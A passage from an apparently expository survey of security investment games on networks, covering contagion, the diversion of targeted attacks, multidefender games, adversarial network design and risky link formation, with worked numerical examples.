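Players may know how many links they have without knowing the whole network. Suppose each neighbour independently passes harm to a player with probability *r*. A player with *d* links then escapes indirect harm with probability (1 − *r*)ᵈ, and the earlier formulas for the value of protection become

partial protection: *pL*(1 − *r*)ᵈ

complete protection: *L*[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)ᵈ]

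More links make partial protection less valuable and complete protection more valuable. If *p* and *r* are both 0.1 and *L* is 1,000, partial protection is worth 90 to a player with one link and about 12 to a player with 20. Complete protection is worth 190 to the first player and about 891 to the second. People with many contacts therefore gain the most from a vaccine, while airlines with few transfer partners gain the most from screening their own passengers' bags. In *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems*, Leduc and Momot find both patterns when players know their own number of links but not the rest of the network.

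The pattern for vaccines is much better for society, because the people who could infect the most others are the most willing to invest. With partial protection, the players who most endanger others have the least reason to invest. This fits Kearns and Ortiz's simulation, in which the busiest airlines did not invest.

Players' risk can also depend on whether those with many links are connected mainly to one another, a pattern called *assortative* mixing. La, in *Effects of Degree Correlations in Interdependent Security*, finds that more assortative mixing reduces players' average exposure to risk from their neighbours if the available protection is effective, and increases it if the protection is poor.

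### Predicting investment on larger networks

The line needs only two equations, but a network of 200 players needs up to 200. Analysts usually solve such games by simulating players who keep adjusting to one another until nobody wants to change. A regulator comparing subsidies would have to repeat the simulation for each subsidy. In *BRAID*, Nowrouzi, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict the equilibrium directly. Their program stores a list of numbers for each player and updates it using messages from that player's neighbours, weighted by the strength of the links. It repeats this update 12 to 20 times to imitate the players' adjustments.

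Nowrouzi and colleagues generated 10,000 solved games for each payoff type and network size, and kept 1,500 for testing. For networks of 3 to 200 players, the program's average error in predicting investment was below 0.5% for two payoff types and below 2% for the third. The program was up to 43 times faster than the usual method.

These games don't involve contagion along paths, so they don't test whether the program could learn the effect of gatekeepers. In the simplest type, player *i* chooses an effort *e*ᵢ at a unit cost of *c*ᵢ, and its best response is

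*e*ᵢ = 1/*c*ᵢ − Σ*X*ᵢⱼ*e*ⱼ

or zero if this is negative, where *X*ᵢⱼ is the strength of neighbour *j*'s effect on player *i*. This is close to Varian's total-effort case, except that each player counts only its neighbours' efforts and gives them different weights.

The tests also leave out some of the cases where position matters most. Nowrouzi and colleagues placed links at random and chose parameters that led nearly every player to invest something. That excludes equilibria like those on Jackson and Zenou's star, where some players invest and the rest don't. They trained a separate model for each network size, so the results don't show whether a model trained on 50 players would work for 200.

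The program is less accurate at predicting how investment responds to change. Its errors were about 2% to 7% for the effect of changing a player's costs, and 11% to 31% for the effect of changing the strength of a link. A regulator could therefore rely on it more to compare subsidies than to predict what players would do if their connections changed.

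## What changes when the attacker chooses its target?

When an attack starts at a random node, one player's protection cannot send it to somebody else. But a thief or hacker who looks for weak targets may respond to one player's protection by attacking another player instead. This is called *diversion*, and it gives protection a negative externality as well as the positive one of keeping harm from spreading.

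Acemoglu and colleagues trace the idea to de Meza and Gould's *The Social Efficiency of Private Decisions to Enforce Property Rights* (1992), which showed that owners may spend more or less on enforcing their property rights than is socially efficient, even in a perfectly competitive economy. Diversion also affects who suffers. In Anderson and Bandiera's *Private enforcement and social efficiency* (2005), protection bought by rich owners deflects predators onto low-value properties.

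Diversion depends on the attacker responding to protection. Acemoglu and colleagues note that when an attacker picks targets by their characteristics but ignores their security investments, the results are very similar to those of random attack.

### Two targets

In the simplest model in Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik's *Multidefender Security Games* (2015), targets are not linked, so one owner's protection affects other owners only by diverting the attack. Suppose two owners each have a target worth 10. Protecting it all the time costs 6, and protecting it part of the time costs proportionally less. The attacker sees how often each target is protected and attacks the one protected less often, or picks at random if they are equal.

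If both owners protect their targets half the time, each pays 3 and expects to lose 2.5. An owner who raised protection to 51% would pay 3.06 and never be attacked. The other owner would respond in the same way, and the increases would stop only when both protect their targets all the time. Neither will cut back, because giving up protection would save 6 and lose 10. Together they pay 12, whereas without any protection they would have lost 10, since the attacker hits only one target.

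With *n* owners, targets worth *v* and protection costing *c* per target, full protection is the only equilibrium if *v* is at least *c*. If *v* is also less than *nc*, leaving every target unprotected would cost less in total, and the price of anarchy is *nc*/*v*. With ten owners in the example, it is 60/10 = 6. If *v* is less than *c*, there is no equilibrium, even when owners can randomise. Nash's theorem does not guarantee one here, because the attacker sees the owners' probabilities of protecting before choosing a target, and a tiny change in one probability can redirect the whole attack.

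Lou and colleagues also found that if owners bear some loss even when nobody attacks them, the price of anarchy stays below a constant, however many owners there are. This result, which they call surprising, follows mostly from arithmetic. Adding a fixed loss of 1 for each of the ten owners raises the totals from 60 and 10 to 70 and 20. The ratio falls from 6 to 3.5, but the owners make the same choices and still waste 50.

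### Linked players

On a network, a player's investment can divert attacks to others, but it also helps protect them by stopping contagion. Acemoglu and colleagues return to their model in which player *i* chooses a probability *q*ᵢ of being immune, but now an attacker observes these investments and chooses the probability φᵢ of attacking each player. The attacker maximises the expected share of the network infected, minus (θ/2)φᵢ² for each player, which discourages concentrating the attack on one target. If θ is large, the attacker spreads its attack almost evenly, as in random attack.

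They include this cost partly because, without it, there may be no equilibrium unless players randomise, as in one version of the weakest-target game. The race between two unlinked players ended at full protection in the previous example, but it could not do so in their model because the marginal cost of investment rises without limit as immunity becomes certain.

Two linked players are enough to show both externalities. As long as neither is certain to be the target, the attacker hits player 1 with probability

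φ₁ = 1/2 + (*q*₂ − *q*₁)/(4θ)

In a symmetric equilibrium, each player's investment *q* satisfies

*c*′(*q*) = 1 − *q*/2 + *q*(1 − *q*)/(4θ)

The first two terms on the right are the same as under random attack, and the third is the benefit of diversion. It contains *q* because sending the attack to a neighbour helps only if the neighbour is immune. Otherwise the infection comes back along the link. At the social optimum,

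*c*′(*q*) = 3/2 − *q*

Diversion has no place in this condition, since one player's gain from it is the other's loss.

Acemoglu and colleagues give an example with *c*′(*q*) = *q*/[2(1 − *q*)] and θ = 1/12. Each player invests 0.59 under random attack, and the optimum is 0.63. They report an equilibrium investment of 0.66 under targeted attack, but the attack cost they print implies about 0.71. Both figures exceed the optimum, so players overinvest.

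In this example, players overinvest when θ is below about 0.32, which is half the optimal investment, although no equilibrium exists without randomising if θ is very close to zero. Above 0.32 they underinvest. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that players always underinvest when θ is at least 1 on *strongly symmetric* networks, where any two players could swap places without changing anything, as in a clique. They also give conditions meant to guarantee overinvestment on these networks, but as printed these contradict each other. Let *z* be the investment at which marginal cost is 1/*n*. One condition implies that *z* is below θ/*n*², while another requires it to be above θ. The two-player example shows that overinvestment can occur, but not how common it is on larger networks.

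Targeted attack also makes investments partly complementary. A neighbour's investment still makes a player safer from contagion, but it also makes the player a more likely target, which gives the player a reason to invest more. In the two-player example, the second effect is stronger when both players invest equally and θ is below 1/2.

Acemoglu and colleagues describe this as an arms race and attribute overinvestment to it. But complementarity alone does not cause overinvestment. When θ is 0.4, the two players' investments are complements, yet both invest too little. They invest too much only if diverting attacks to the neighbour harms it more than stopping contagion helps it.

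Some players invest less under targeted attack than under random attack. A player at a junction between several branches of a tree gives the most protection against attacks that start in small branches, because it separates those branches from most of the network. If this player invests more, the attacker shifts towards the large branches. That helps the player if the large branches are mostly far away, because many of the players in between might be immune. If the large branches are mostly close, the player may do better to invest less, so that the attacker keeps targeting the small, distant branches.

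### An attacker who cannot see the defences

Defenders can divert an attack only if the attacker can see who is protected. In *Interdependent Defense Games*, Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz (2012) instead let the attacker and defenders choose at the same time. Their games keep the structure of the airline model, but the attacker chooses at most one player to attack. A defender's actual investment therefore cannot divert the attack, although the attacker still prefers targets it expects to be unprotected.

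Chan and colleagues assume that every player would invest if it knew it was the target and faced no other risk, and that attacking any unprotected player is worth the attacker's cost. Every equilibrium then involves randomising, because if the attacker were certain to hit one player, that player would invest and the attacker would prefer another target.

They describe every equilibrium for the case in which protection removes direct risk but does nothing against transfers. With at most one attack, a player cannot suffer both a direct hit and a transferred one, so one airline's neglect no longer reduces the value of another's screening the way it did when two bombs could reach the same plane. Each player needs to consider only how likely the attacker is to target it.

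Suppose three players, A, B and C, each have 1,000 to lose and can buy protection for 200. A direct attack on an unprotected player destroys it with probability 0.5. The harm may instead pass from A to either of the other two, with probability 0.2 each, or from B to one other player, also with probability 0.2, but it never passes from C. An attack costs the attacker 100. Protection is worth buying for a player whose probability of being attacked directly is above 200/500 = 0.4.

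| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected damage from attacking the player if unprotected | 900 | 700 | 500 |
| Probability that the attacker chooses the player | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability that the player invests | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0 |

A and B invest just often enough that an attack on any of the three would cause an expected 500 in damage. A invests most often, although it does not care what happens to the others, because it would otherwise be the most rewarding target. Chan and colleagues call this an implicit form of cooperation. The result is the opposite of that in Kearns and Ortiz's simulation with fixed risks, where the busiest airlines did not invest.

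This cooperation can still leave too little protection. The three players expect to pay about 646 in total, including their losses. If they could commit to investing with probabilities just above 0.89, 0.86 and 0.80, an attack would no longer be worth its cost, and their expected total would fall to about 509.

Finding the equilibrium takes little more than sorting a list. The method ranks players by the damage an attack on them would do, minus the cost of the attack. Going down the ranking, it assigns each player the probability of attack that makes the player indifferent between investing in protection and not investing, until the probabilities add up to 1. Players further down are neither attacked nor protected. If the probabilities add up to less than 1, the attacker sometimes attacks no one. The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of players,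 and there is almost always only one equilibrium. This is much easier than finding all the equilibria of the original model. However, the method does not work if protection blocks some transfers.

Chan and colleagues studied this case using a procedure in which the players and attacker gradually adjust their strategies. They ran it on a map of the internet with 27,106 nodes, each a separately run network, and 100,402 links. In a game with fixed parameters, they found equilibria in which no node invested in protection. Protection cost only a thousandth of the possible loss, but the attacker could spread the chance of its single attack over about 1,000 nodes, which probably left each with too little risk to justify investing. The attacker mostly chose nodes with few or no outgoing links. The parameters were invented, so the result is weak evidence about real networks. *Interdependent defense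 games with applications to internet security* later compared this procedure with smooth best-response dynamics, which was more efficient and came closer to equilibrium.

### How many owners should share the defence?

In most of these models each player owns one node, but a power company or an internet provider owns many. Lou and colleagues divided networks of 64 targets among different numbers of owners, from a single owner to one per target. They used a grid, networks with random links and networks with a few large hubs. An attacker saw how often each target was protected, and a successful attack could spread along each link with a given probability.

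When attacks rarely spread, dividing the network among owners had little effect on welfare until there were many of them. Welfare then fell sharply, mainly because owners spent too much trying to divert attacks. When attacks spread easily, welfare was lowest with an intermediate number of owners, who spent far too little. With one owner for each target, spending and welfare were often close to the optimum.

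An owner with several targets has less to gain from diversion, because the attack may move to another of its targets or come back to it through the network. The underinvestment caused by contagion remains. Lou and colleagues add that the central targets most in need of protection often belong to different owners, and protecting its share may not be worthwhile for one owner if the rest do not protect theirs. With 64 owners, the incentive to divert attacks is strong again and seems to offset the underinvestment. The good result therefore comes from two distortions that happen to cancel, so breaking up a network's ownership in the hope of repeating it would be risky.

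On parts of three real power networks, overinvestment was the main problem even when failures spread fairly easily, but only if there were many owners. These results, like those for the artificial networks, come from a search that looks for approximate equilibria and may miss some.

### When information is already shared

Diverting an attacker to another player is less useful when that attack would do the same harm. In de Witte, Frasca and colleagues' *Protecting shared information in networks* (2019), each of *n* players has one confidential document, which passes along each link with probability *p*. An attacker then breaks into one player's system and, if it succeeds, steals every document there. A player can make its own system safer but cannot protect copies of its document held elsewhere.

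Let *D* be the expected number of documents that each player holds, including its own. Investing *q* costs a player α*q*²/2, and attacking a player with probability *a* costs the attacker ω*a*²/2. On networks such as rings and cliques, where every position is equivalent, the investments are:

equilibrium under random attack: 1/(α*n*)

equilibrium under targeted attack: [(*n* − *D*)*D* + ω]/[(*n* − *D*)*D* + α*n*ω]

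optimum under either kind of attack: *D*/(α*n*)

Under random attack, players consider only their own document, so they underinvest whenever anything is shared. Under targeted attack, they always invest at least as much as under random attack, but this may be more or less than the optimum. With five players and α = ω = 1, the formulas give:

| Documents each player holds | Equilibrium, random attack | Equilibrium, targeted attack | Optimum |
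|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

If nothing is shared, a player that diverts the attack saves its document, and the players invest almost three times the optimal amount. If everyone holds every document, diverting the attack doesn't help a player, because a break-in at any system exposes the same documents. Players go from investing too much to investing too little when each holds about 3.15 documents. That happens at a sharing probability of about 0.57 on a ring and 0.31 in a clique, where documents can travel by more routes. Players therefore invest too little when a successful attack would expose the most information. De Witte and colleagues found the same pattern in calculations for a five-player star, where positions are not equivalent.

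The optimum is the same for both kinds of attack because equal investments leave the attacker no reason to prefer one player. In this game the marginal cost of protection starts at zero, so every player is always worth protecting at least a little, and sacrificing one badly protected player to draw the attack does not help. That sacrifice did help in the earlier weakest-target game, where the cost of protection rose in proportion to its level.

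### Private defence and shared detection

Firms can also jointly fund attack detection. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, argues that they spend too much on private defence and too little on shared detection. The title refers to how an attacker's investment in AI makes the defender's AI less effective. The formal model has one attacker and one defender with *N* entry points. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much signals from one entry point help detect attacks at another.

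If the defender has to divide a fixed capacity to process signals among its entry points, the effect of a little more attack investment, relative to that of a little more defence, starts out proportional to

*N*/[1 + γ(*N* − 1)]

With ten entry points instead of one, the attacker's relative advantage is ten times as large if γ is 0, about five times as large if γ is 0.1, and no larger if γ is 1. Connecting signals can therefore cancel the disadvantage of having more entry points to defend.

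Bono then extends the argument informally to many firms. An attacker picks the firm it expects to gain the most from attacking, so each firm's spending on defence pushes the attacker towards others, and firms overspend. But some attack patterns show up only in signals from many firms. A firm that shares its signals helps all the others and gets only part of the benefit, so firms share too little. Bono says that the claim about sharing is argued by analogy with the results for a single defender, not derived from a game between firms. The claim that both problems occur together is also not formally derived for many defenders.

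The first half has more support, since diversion causes overinvestment in several of the models above, but it is not a general rule. Bono calls private defence a zero-sum contest for position, which would be true only if protection moved attacks to other targets without reducing total damage. In Lou and colleagues' game with two targets, full protection would be the best outcome if each target were worth 20 instead of 10, because the owners would pay 12 to prevent a loss of 20.

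## What network should a designer choose?

The owner of a network can often choose its links as well as its defences. For example, a bank could route all its branches' computers through one centre or split them into separate systems.

Most of the earlier models included only the danger that links bring, because their players cared only about their own losses. Models of network design usually also include a benefit from being connected. A component of *x* nodes has a value *f*(*x*) that grows more than proportionally with *x*. With *f*(*x*) = *x*², for example, each node gets 1 for every node it can reach, including itself, so one network of 12 nodes is worth 144, while two separate networks of six are worth 72 in total.

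### One planner for links and defence

In Goyal and Vigier's *Attack, defence, and contagion in networks* (2014), a designer draws the network and spreads a fixed number of defence units over its nodes. An adversary sees the result and places its own attack units. Unprotected nodes fall without a fight. If *a* attack units meet *d* defence units on a node, the attack succeeds with probability

*a*^γ/(*a*^γ + *d*^γ)

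where γ is a positive number that sets how much the larger force is favoured. The loser's units disappear, and attack units that win can move on to neighbouring nodes.

Goyal and Vigier find that in many circumstances the designer should build a star and put every defence unit on its hub. Dziubiński, Goyal and Vigier (2015), in *Conflict and Networks*, show why with an example of 12 nodes and four units on each side. On the star, the adversary takes four outer nodes and then attacks the hub, four units against four. The hub holds half the time, and eight nodes survive. Otherwise, all 12 are lost. If a network of *x* surviving nodes is worth *x*², the star is worth 32 on average.

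Suppose the designer instead links two hubs, each with five outer nodes and two defence units. The adversary takes two outer nodes on each side and attacks both hubs, two units against two. If only one hub falls, the attackers who won there then attack the other. Eight nodes survive with probability 1/4, four with probability 1/4, and none with probability 1/2. The average value is only 20, because the second hub gives the adversary another chance to win without giving the designer any more defence.

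The general theorem compares only connected networks, requires many nodes, and assumes that the number of attack units is a multiple of the number of defence units. Goyal and Vigier also identify conditions under which several hubs or separate components do better.

The case for the star depends on defence being available. Dziubiński and Goyal (2012), in *Network Design and Defence*, study threats that do not spread, such as sabotage of railway stations. Links and protection both cost money, protection always works, and the adversary can remove up to *k* nodes. In the simplest version, the network is worth 1 if all surviving nodes are connected and 0 otherwise. The designer can keep them connected with a star whose hub is protected, which needs *n* − 1 links, or with an unprotected network that has enough links to survive any *k* removals, which needs *n*(*k* + 1)/2 links, rounded up. With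 six nodes and two removals, the star needs five links and the unprotected network nine, so the star is cheaper if protecting a node costs less than four links. If both options cost more than the network is worth, the designer builds nothing.

Dziubiński and Goyal show that a designer who also values disconnected pieces protects no nodes, one node or all of them, if *f* grows more than proportionally as before. Each extra node that survives adds more value than the last, so if it is worth protecting one outer node, it is worth protecting them all. This pattern may not hold if protection sometimes fails. If an attack on a protected node succeeds 10% of the time, the star breaks into separate nodes 10% of the time. The designer can reduce this to 1% by protecting two hubs and linking each of them to all four other nodes, but this requires three more links and a second unit of protection.

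If an attack can spread through links, a designer who cannot afford protection should split the network into separate components rather than add spare links, which would carry the attack to every node.

### Which nodes of an existing network need defending?

Railway operators cannot rebuild their network every time the threat changes, so Dziubiński and Goyal (2014), in *How to Defend a Network?*, take the links as given and ask which nodes to protect, again without contagion. They call a set of nodes a *separator* if removing it breaks the network into more pieces. When attacks are expensive, an adversary will attack only if it can break up the network, so the defender needs to protect a *transversal*, a set that includes at least one node from every separator worth attacking. In a star of six nodes, protecting the hub is enough. In a ring of six, any two nodes that are not neighbours form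 a separator, so the defender must protect four nodes.

The defender need not spend more when attacks become cheaper. Suppose the network is a star of four nodes, a connected component of *x* nodes has value *x*², and protecting a node costs 3.5. Removing the hub reduces the network's value from 16 to 3.

| Adversary's cost per node attacked | Nodes the defender protects |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | All four |
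| 1 to 5 | None |
| 5 to 13 | The hub |
| Above 13 | None |

Above 13, the adversary does not attack. Between 1 and 5, if the defender protected the hub, the adversary would remove two or three outer nodes instead, so the defender does better by losing the hub and keeping three isolated nodes.

Dziubiński and Goyal also find that the defender may do best to leave a key node unprotected and protect a larger set of other nodes. Adding links can leave the defender worse off.

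If the nodes choose their own protection, their choices are substitutes within a separator, because one protected node is enough to block that separator. Their choices are complements between separators, because blocking one achieves little if the adversary can use another. The resulting losses can be very large.

### When nodes choose their own protection

Cerdeiro, Dziubiński and Goyal, in *Individual Security, Contagion, and Network Design* (2017), combine design, contagion and individual choice. The game has three steps:

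1. The designer chooses the links between *n* nodes.
2. The nodes see the network and decide at the same time whether to buy complete protection at a cost of *c*.
3. The adversary sees who has protection and picks one node to attack, or picks at random among several. If that node is unprotected, the attack eliminates it and every node it can reach through unprotected nodes.

A surviving node gets an equal share of its component's value, *f*(*x*)/*x*, less *c* if it bought protection. An eliminated node gets nothing. The designer wants the highest total payoff, while the adversary wants to leave as little network value as possible.

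With 12 nodes and value *x*², a planner who could also dictate protection would choose among three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the adversary eliminates | Total payoff | Best when *c* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any connected network, all protected | Nothing | 144 − 12*c* | Below about 2.1 |
| Star, only the hub protected | One outer node | 121 − *c* | About 2.1 to 85 |
| Two groups of six, none protected | One group | 36 | Above 85 |

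The first switch comes at 23/11, where protecting the 11 outer nodes costs exactly the 23 that it saves. The second comes at 121 − 36 = 85. (The article's text gives *n*²/4 for this second threshold, which would be 36, but its own general formula gives 85.)

### A hub that will not pay

A hub that protects itself when nobody else does ends up in a component of 11 and gets 11 − *c*. Without protection, it gets nothing, because the adversary attacks it and eliminates the whole star. The hub will therefore pay at most 11 for protection worth up to 85 to the group, which is ordinary underinvestment caused by a positive externality.

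No choice of links can solve this problem. When *c* is above 11, protection is worthwhile for a node on any network only if all the others buy it too, and above 12 it is never worthwhile. The designer's best option is then two unprotected groups of six. If protection costs 20, these groups give a total of 36, compared with 101 for a star with a protected hub. Cerdeiro and colleagues suggest subsidising some nodes or giving them a larger share of the network's value. In this example, paying the hub just over 9 would be enough to make it buy protection.

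Splitting works less well if nodes can choose how much protection to buy. Two equal groups may then keep buying more to divert the attack to each other, like the two owners of equally valuable targets. To prevent this, Cerdeiro and colleagues propose making one group clearly the largest, with enough links that its connectivity doesn't depend on any single node. For 12 nodes, their method gives groups of six, five and one. The adversary eliminates the group of six, leaving a value of 26, compared with 36 for two groups of six.

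### Too much protection on a star

When *c* is between about 2.1 and 11, the hub is willing to protect itself, but the outer nodes may also protect themselves. At a cost of 10, it is an equilibrium for all 12 nodes to buy protection. Each gets 2, and any node that gave up its protection would become the only target and get nothing. The total is 24, compared with 111 if only the hub were protected. Even two unprotected groups of six would have a total above 24.

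Whether this happens depends on how the adversary chooses among equally good targets. If only the hub has protection, the adversary gains the same from attacking any of the 11 outer nodes. If it picks one uniformly at random, each outer node survives with probability 10/11 and has an expected payoff of 10, while protection would give it 11 − *c*. It will buy protection only if *c* is 1 or less, so protecting only the hub is an equilibrium. But if everyone can predict which outer node the adversary will attack, that node's expected payoff is 0 and it will pay up to 11 for protection. The adversary then attacks another node, which also buys protection, and this continues until all 12 have it.

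Cerdeiro and colleagues say in their introduction that full protection is the star's only equilibrium. That is true for a predictable adversary, but they later prove that protecting only the hub is also an equilibrium when the adversary chooses evenly among targets. Full protection is still an equilibrium in that case because the risk falls on fewer nodes as others buy protection. At a cost of 5, for example, an outer node is better off buying protection if only one other node is unprotected.

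A designer who fears the worse equilibrium can split the network and sacrifice part of it. Full protection is an equilibrium on every connected network in this range of costs, so the designer cannot rule it out without splitting the network. Cerdeiro and colleagues give an example with a 12-node star and a separate five-node clique. Once the star's hub has protection, the adversary attacks the clique, because eliminating it reduces the network's value by 25, while eliminating one of the star's outer nodes would reduce it by 23. The clique's members don't buy protection, because surviving is worth at most 5 to each of them, and the star's outer nodes don't need it.

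When protecting a node costs 11, this arrangement gives a total payoff of 133 after protection costs, compared with 102 if all 17 nodes were connected and protected. Cerdeiro and colleagues say it works for costs from 10 to 16, but it fails above 12, because the hub gains only 12 from surviving and would not pay more than that for protection.

Splitting the network can also waste value. A single star of 17 nodes with only its hub protected would give 245, so the split loses 112 if the adversary chooses evenly and the nodes expect only the hub to buy protection. The designer therefore has to judge how the adversary and the nodes will behave before deciding that a connected network is too risky.

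### Starting a cascade

When protection is cheap, the danger is that nobody buys it. Suppose it costs 2 and the 12 nodes form a clique. If all the nodes buy protection, each gets 10. If none does, the adversary eliminates them all. This is also an equilibrium, because a single node that bought protection would survive alone and get 1 − 2 = −1. The choices are strategic complements here, as they were for airlines that could not screen transferred bags.

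The designer can prevent this with a *critical node*, one that saves a large part of the network if it alone has protection. Cerdeiro and colleagues build a *windmill*, in which separate cliques are all linked to one hub. With 12 nodes, the cliques could have six and five members. The cascade then runs as follows:

- If only the hub has protection, the adversary eliminates the clique of six. The hub survives with the other five and gets 6 − 2 = 4, so it buys protection even if nobody else does.
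- Each member of the clique of six now expects to be eliminated. Buying protection gives one of them at least 7 − 2 = 5.
- This leaves two groups of five unprotected nodes. If the adversary picks either with equal probability, an unprotected node expects 3.5, while protection gives it 5.
- The same reasoning applies as the groups shrink, until all 12 nodes have protection and the total is 120.

The sizes of the cliques matter because an outer node must face enough danger to buy protection. On a star, the adversary can spread its attack over 11 outer nodes, and none of them will buy protection at a cost of 2. With 12 nodes, though, a star with only its hub protected gives 119, just 1 less than the windmill. Most of the benefit comes from having a critical node, which removes the danger that everyone is eliminated.

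Cerdeiro and colleagues show that underinvestment can also occur because a node's protection leads the adversary to cut that node off from the rest. Their example has 23 nodes, a component of *x* nodes is worth *x*⁴, and protection costs between 1,331 and about 2,072. Two nodes buy protection, the adversary eliminates ten others, and 13 survive. If one of the ten bought protection, the same attack would leave 14 connected nodes, worth 38,416. The adversary would do better to attack a different node and leave two separate components of 11, worth 29,282 together. The node that bought protection would then get only 1,331, less than it paid. Full protection would be best for the group, but no eliminated node can gain if it is the only one of them to buy protection. A windmill avoids this problem because every node links directly to the protected hub, so no attack can separate the survivors.

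### Do larger networks solve the problem?

Payoffs in this model are benefits, so the price of anarchy is the planner's total payoff divided by the total payoff in the worst equilibrium on the designer's network. The designer chooses that network with the worst equilibrium in mind. Cerdeiro and colleagues prove that for value functions such as *x*², this ratio approaches 1 as the network grows if the cost of protection stays fixed.

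Part of the reason is that a larger network gives its hub more to lose. A hub that would not pay 20 for protection in a star of 12 nodes would pay it in a star of 21. The rest is mostly that the benefits of connection grow with the square of the number of nodes, while spending on protection grows only in proportion to the number of nodes. If protection costs 5 and every node on a star buys it when only the hub should, the total is 84 instead of 116 with 12 nodes, and 995,000 instead of 997,996 with 1,000 nodes. The ratio between the totals falls from 1.38 to 1.003, even though the nodes behave no better and the waste rises from 32 to 2,996.

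The result therefore depends on connection remaining valuable. If the benefit per node levels off as the network grows, the ratio can stay above 1 no matter how many nodes there are.

### Random attack

The advice about links changes if the attack starts at a random node. In *Contagion Risk and Network Design*, an earlier draft of the same work, Cerdeiro, Dziubinski and Goyal (2015) found that overprotection then disappears and dense networks reduce underprotection. They recommended splitting the network if an adversary chooses where to attack.

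The 12-node example shows how density can help when protection costs 1.5. On a star with a protected hub, a random attack hits a given outer node with probability 1/12. Protection is worth 12 × 1/12 = 1 to that node, so it won't buy it. But losing an outer node reduces the network's total payoff by 23, so protecting each one is worth 23/12, or about 1.92, to the network, and all of them should be protected. In a clique, an unprotected node can also catch the infection from any other unprotected node, which makes protection worth at least 1.92 to it as long as one other node is unprotected. Eleven of the 12 nodes therefore buy protection. The total payoff after protection costs is 125.6, compared with 121.4 on the star and 126 if every node were protected.

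A dense network exposes nodes to more risk, which leads them to buy protection, so it is dangerous if protection costs too much. At a cost of 5, no member of the clique would buy protection, because it is never worth more than 4, and one random attack would eliminate all 12 nodes. On a star, the hub would still protect itself, and the total would be about 118. A designer who does not know the cost of protection would therefore take a much greater risk with a clique than with a star.

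### Nodes that cannot be trusted

A protected hub is also a poor choice if the hub may be working for the adversary. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (Janus, Skomra and Dziubiński, 2018) adds nodes whose protection is fake. The adversary knows which nodes these are, but the designer and the other nodes do not, so the designer judges each network by its worst case.

With one malicious node and one attack, a designer who also controls protection can use a *generalised star*. This has a core of at least three protected nodes, all linked to one another, and divides the remaining nodes as evenly as possible among them. At worst, the malicious node is in the core, and the attack eliminates it and the outer nodes attached to it. With 12 nodes and value *x*², the guaranteed totals are:

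| Protected nodes | Nodes lost in the worst case | Guaranteed total | If *c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary star) | 12 | −*c* | −5 |
| 4 | 3 | 81 − 4*c* | 61 |
| 6 | 2 | 100 − 6*c* | 70 |
| 12 | 1 | 121 − 12*c* | 61 |

When protection costs 5, the best choice is a core of six nodes, each linked to one outer node. This network guarantees the designer 70, whereas a star with a hub known to be honest would give 116. When protection costs more than 11.25, the designer does better by protecting no nodes and splitting the network in half.

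Janus and colleagues also let the nodes choose their own protection, and prove that the price of anarchy still approaches 1 as the network grows. Their proof covers values such as *x*², for which losing a few nodes hardly matters in a large network. It also assumes a fixed number of malicious nodes, so it doesn't cover a network in which one node in every hundred is malicious however large the network grows.

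## What links do players form when every link carries risk?

Airlines, banks and firms usually choose their own partners, and most links between them need both sides' consent. *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (Jackson and Wolinsky, 1996) introduced a way to predict which networks can last under these conditions. A network is *pairwise stable* if no player would gain by dropping a link, and no two unlinked players could add one that helps at least one of them and hurts neither.

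In the main example, links cost money, and players also benefit from indirect connections. Suppose each of five players gets 0.8 from anyone one link away, 0.64 from anyone two links away, and so on. Each link costs both of its players 0.9. A star, with one player linked to all the others, gives the highest total payoff, 6.88. But the central player gets −0.4 while each outer player gets 1.82, so the central player would drop its links and the star is not stable.

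In Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal's 2000 model, a player can buy a link to another without the other's consent. If benefits do not fade with distance, the equilibrium networks are trees or have no links, because nobody will pay for a link that closes a cycle.

Indirect connections are a benefit in both models. With contagion, they are a danger.

### Too many links

Blume, Easley and colleagues, in *Network Formation in the Presence of Contagious Risk*, let each player earn *a* from every link. Each player then fails on its own with probability *q*, and a failure spreads along each link with probability *p*. A player that fails earns nothing from its links and loses *b*. If it has *d* links and its total chance of failing is φ, its expected payoff is

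*ad*(1 − φ) − *b*φ

Blume and colleagues call a network stable if it meets Jackson and Wolinsky's condition on adding links and no player would gain by dropping all its links at once. They assume that a link to an average stranger is well worth having, but a link to someone certain to fail is not.

If a failure spreads across each link with probability *p*, a failed player with *d* links passes it to about *pd* others. Cascades die out when *pd* is below 1, but can keep growing until they reach a large part of the network when it is above 1. The critical number of links per player is therefore 1/*p*, or 100 if *p* is 0.01.

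Blume and colleagues judge a network by the payoff of its worst-off player, not by the total payoff. They prove that when *p* and *q* are small, the highest payoff that any network can guarantee this player is close to *a*/*p*, which is what a player would earn from 1/*p* links if almost nobody failed. In every stable network, the worst-off player gets only a small fraction of this.

For example, let *a* = 1, *b* = 1,000 and *p* = *q* = 0.01, and suppose that everyone in a very large network has the same number of randomly chosen partners.

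| Links per player | Chance of failing | Payoff | Gain to each of two strangers who add a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | −10 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 29 | 0.78 |
| 70 | 3.1% | 37 | 0.65 |
| 90 | 7.0% | 14 | 0.22 |
| 95 | 9.3% | −7 | −0.02 |
| 100 | 12.8% | −41 | −0.36 |

Players do best with about 70 links each, but at that point any two unlinked players would still gain by linking. They keep adding links until each has 95, which leaves them hardly better off than with no links.

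The two players who form a link get all of its benefit, but the link also exposes everyone connected to either of them to more risk. At 90 links, two strangers who link gain 0.22 each, while the rest of the network loses about 7 in total, spread over so many players that each loses very little.

The same happens with other numbers. A new link raises a player's chance of failing by about *p*φ, and failure costs the player *ad* + *b*. Players therefore stop adding links when (*ad* + *b*)*p*φ is about *a*, so their expected loss from failure, (*ad* + *b*)φ, is about *a*/*p*. Their payoff is *ad* minus this loss. If *d* were far above 1/*p*, failure would be so likely that players would leave, so the payoff is close to zero.

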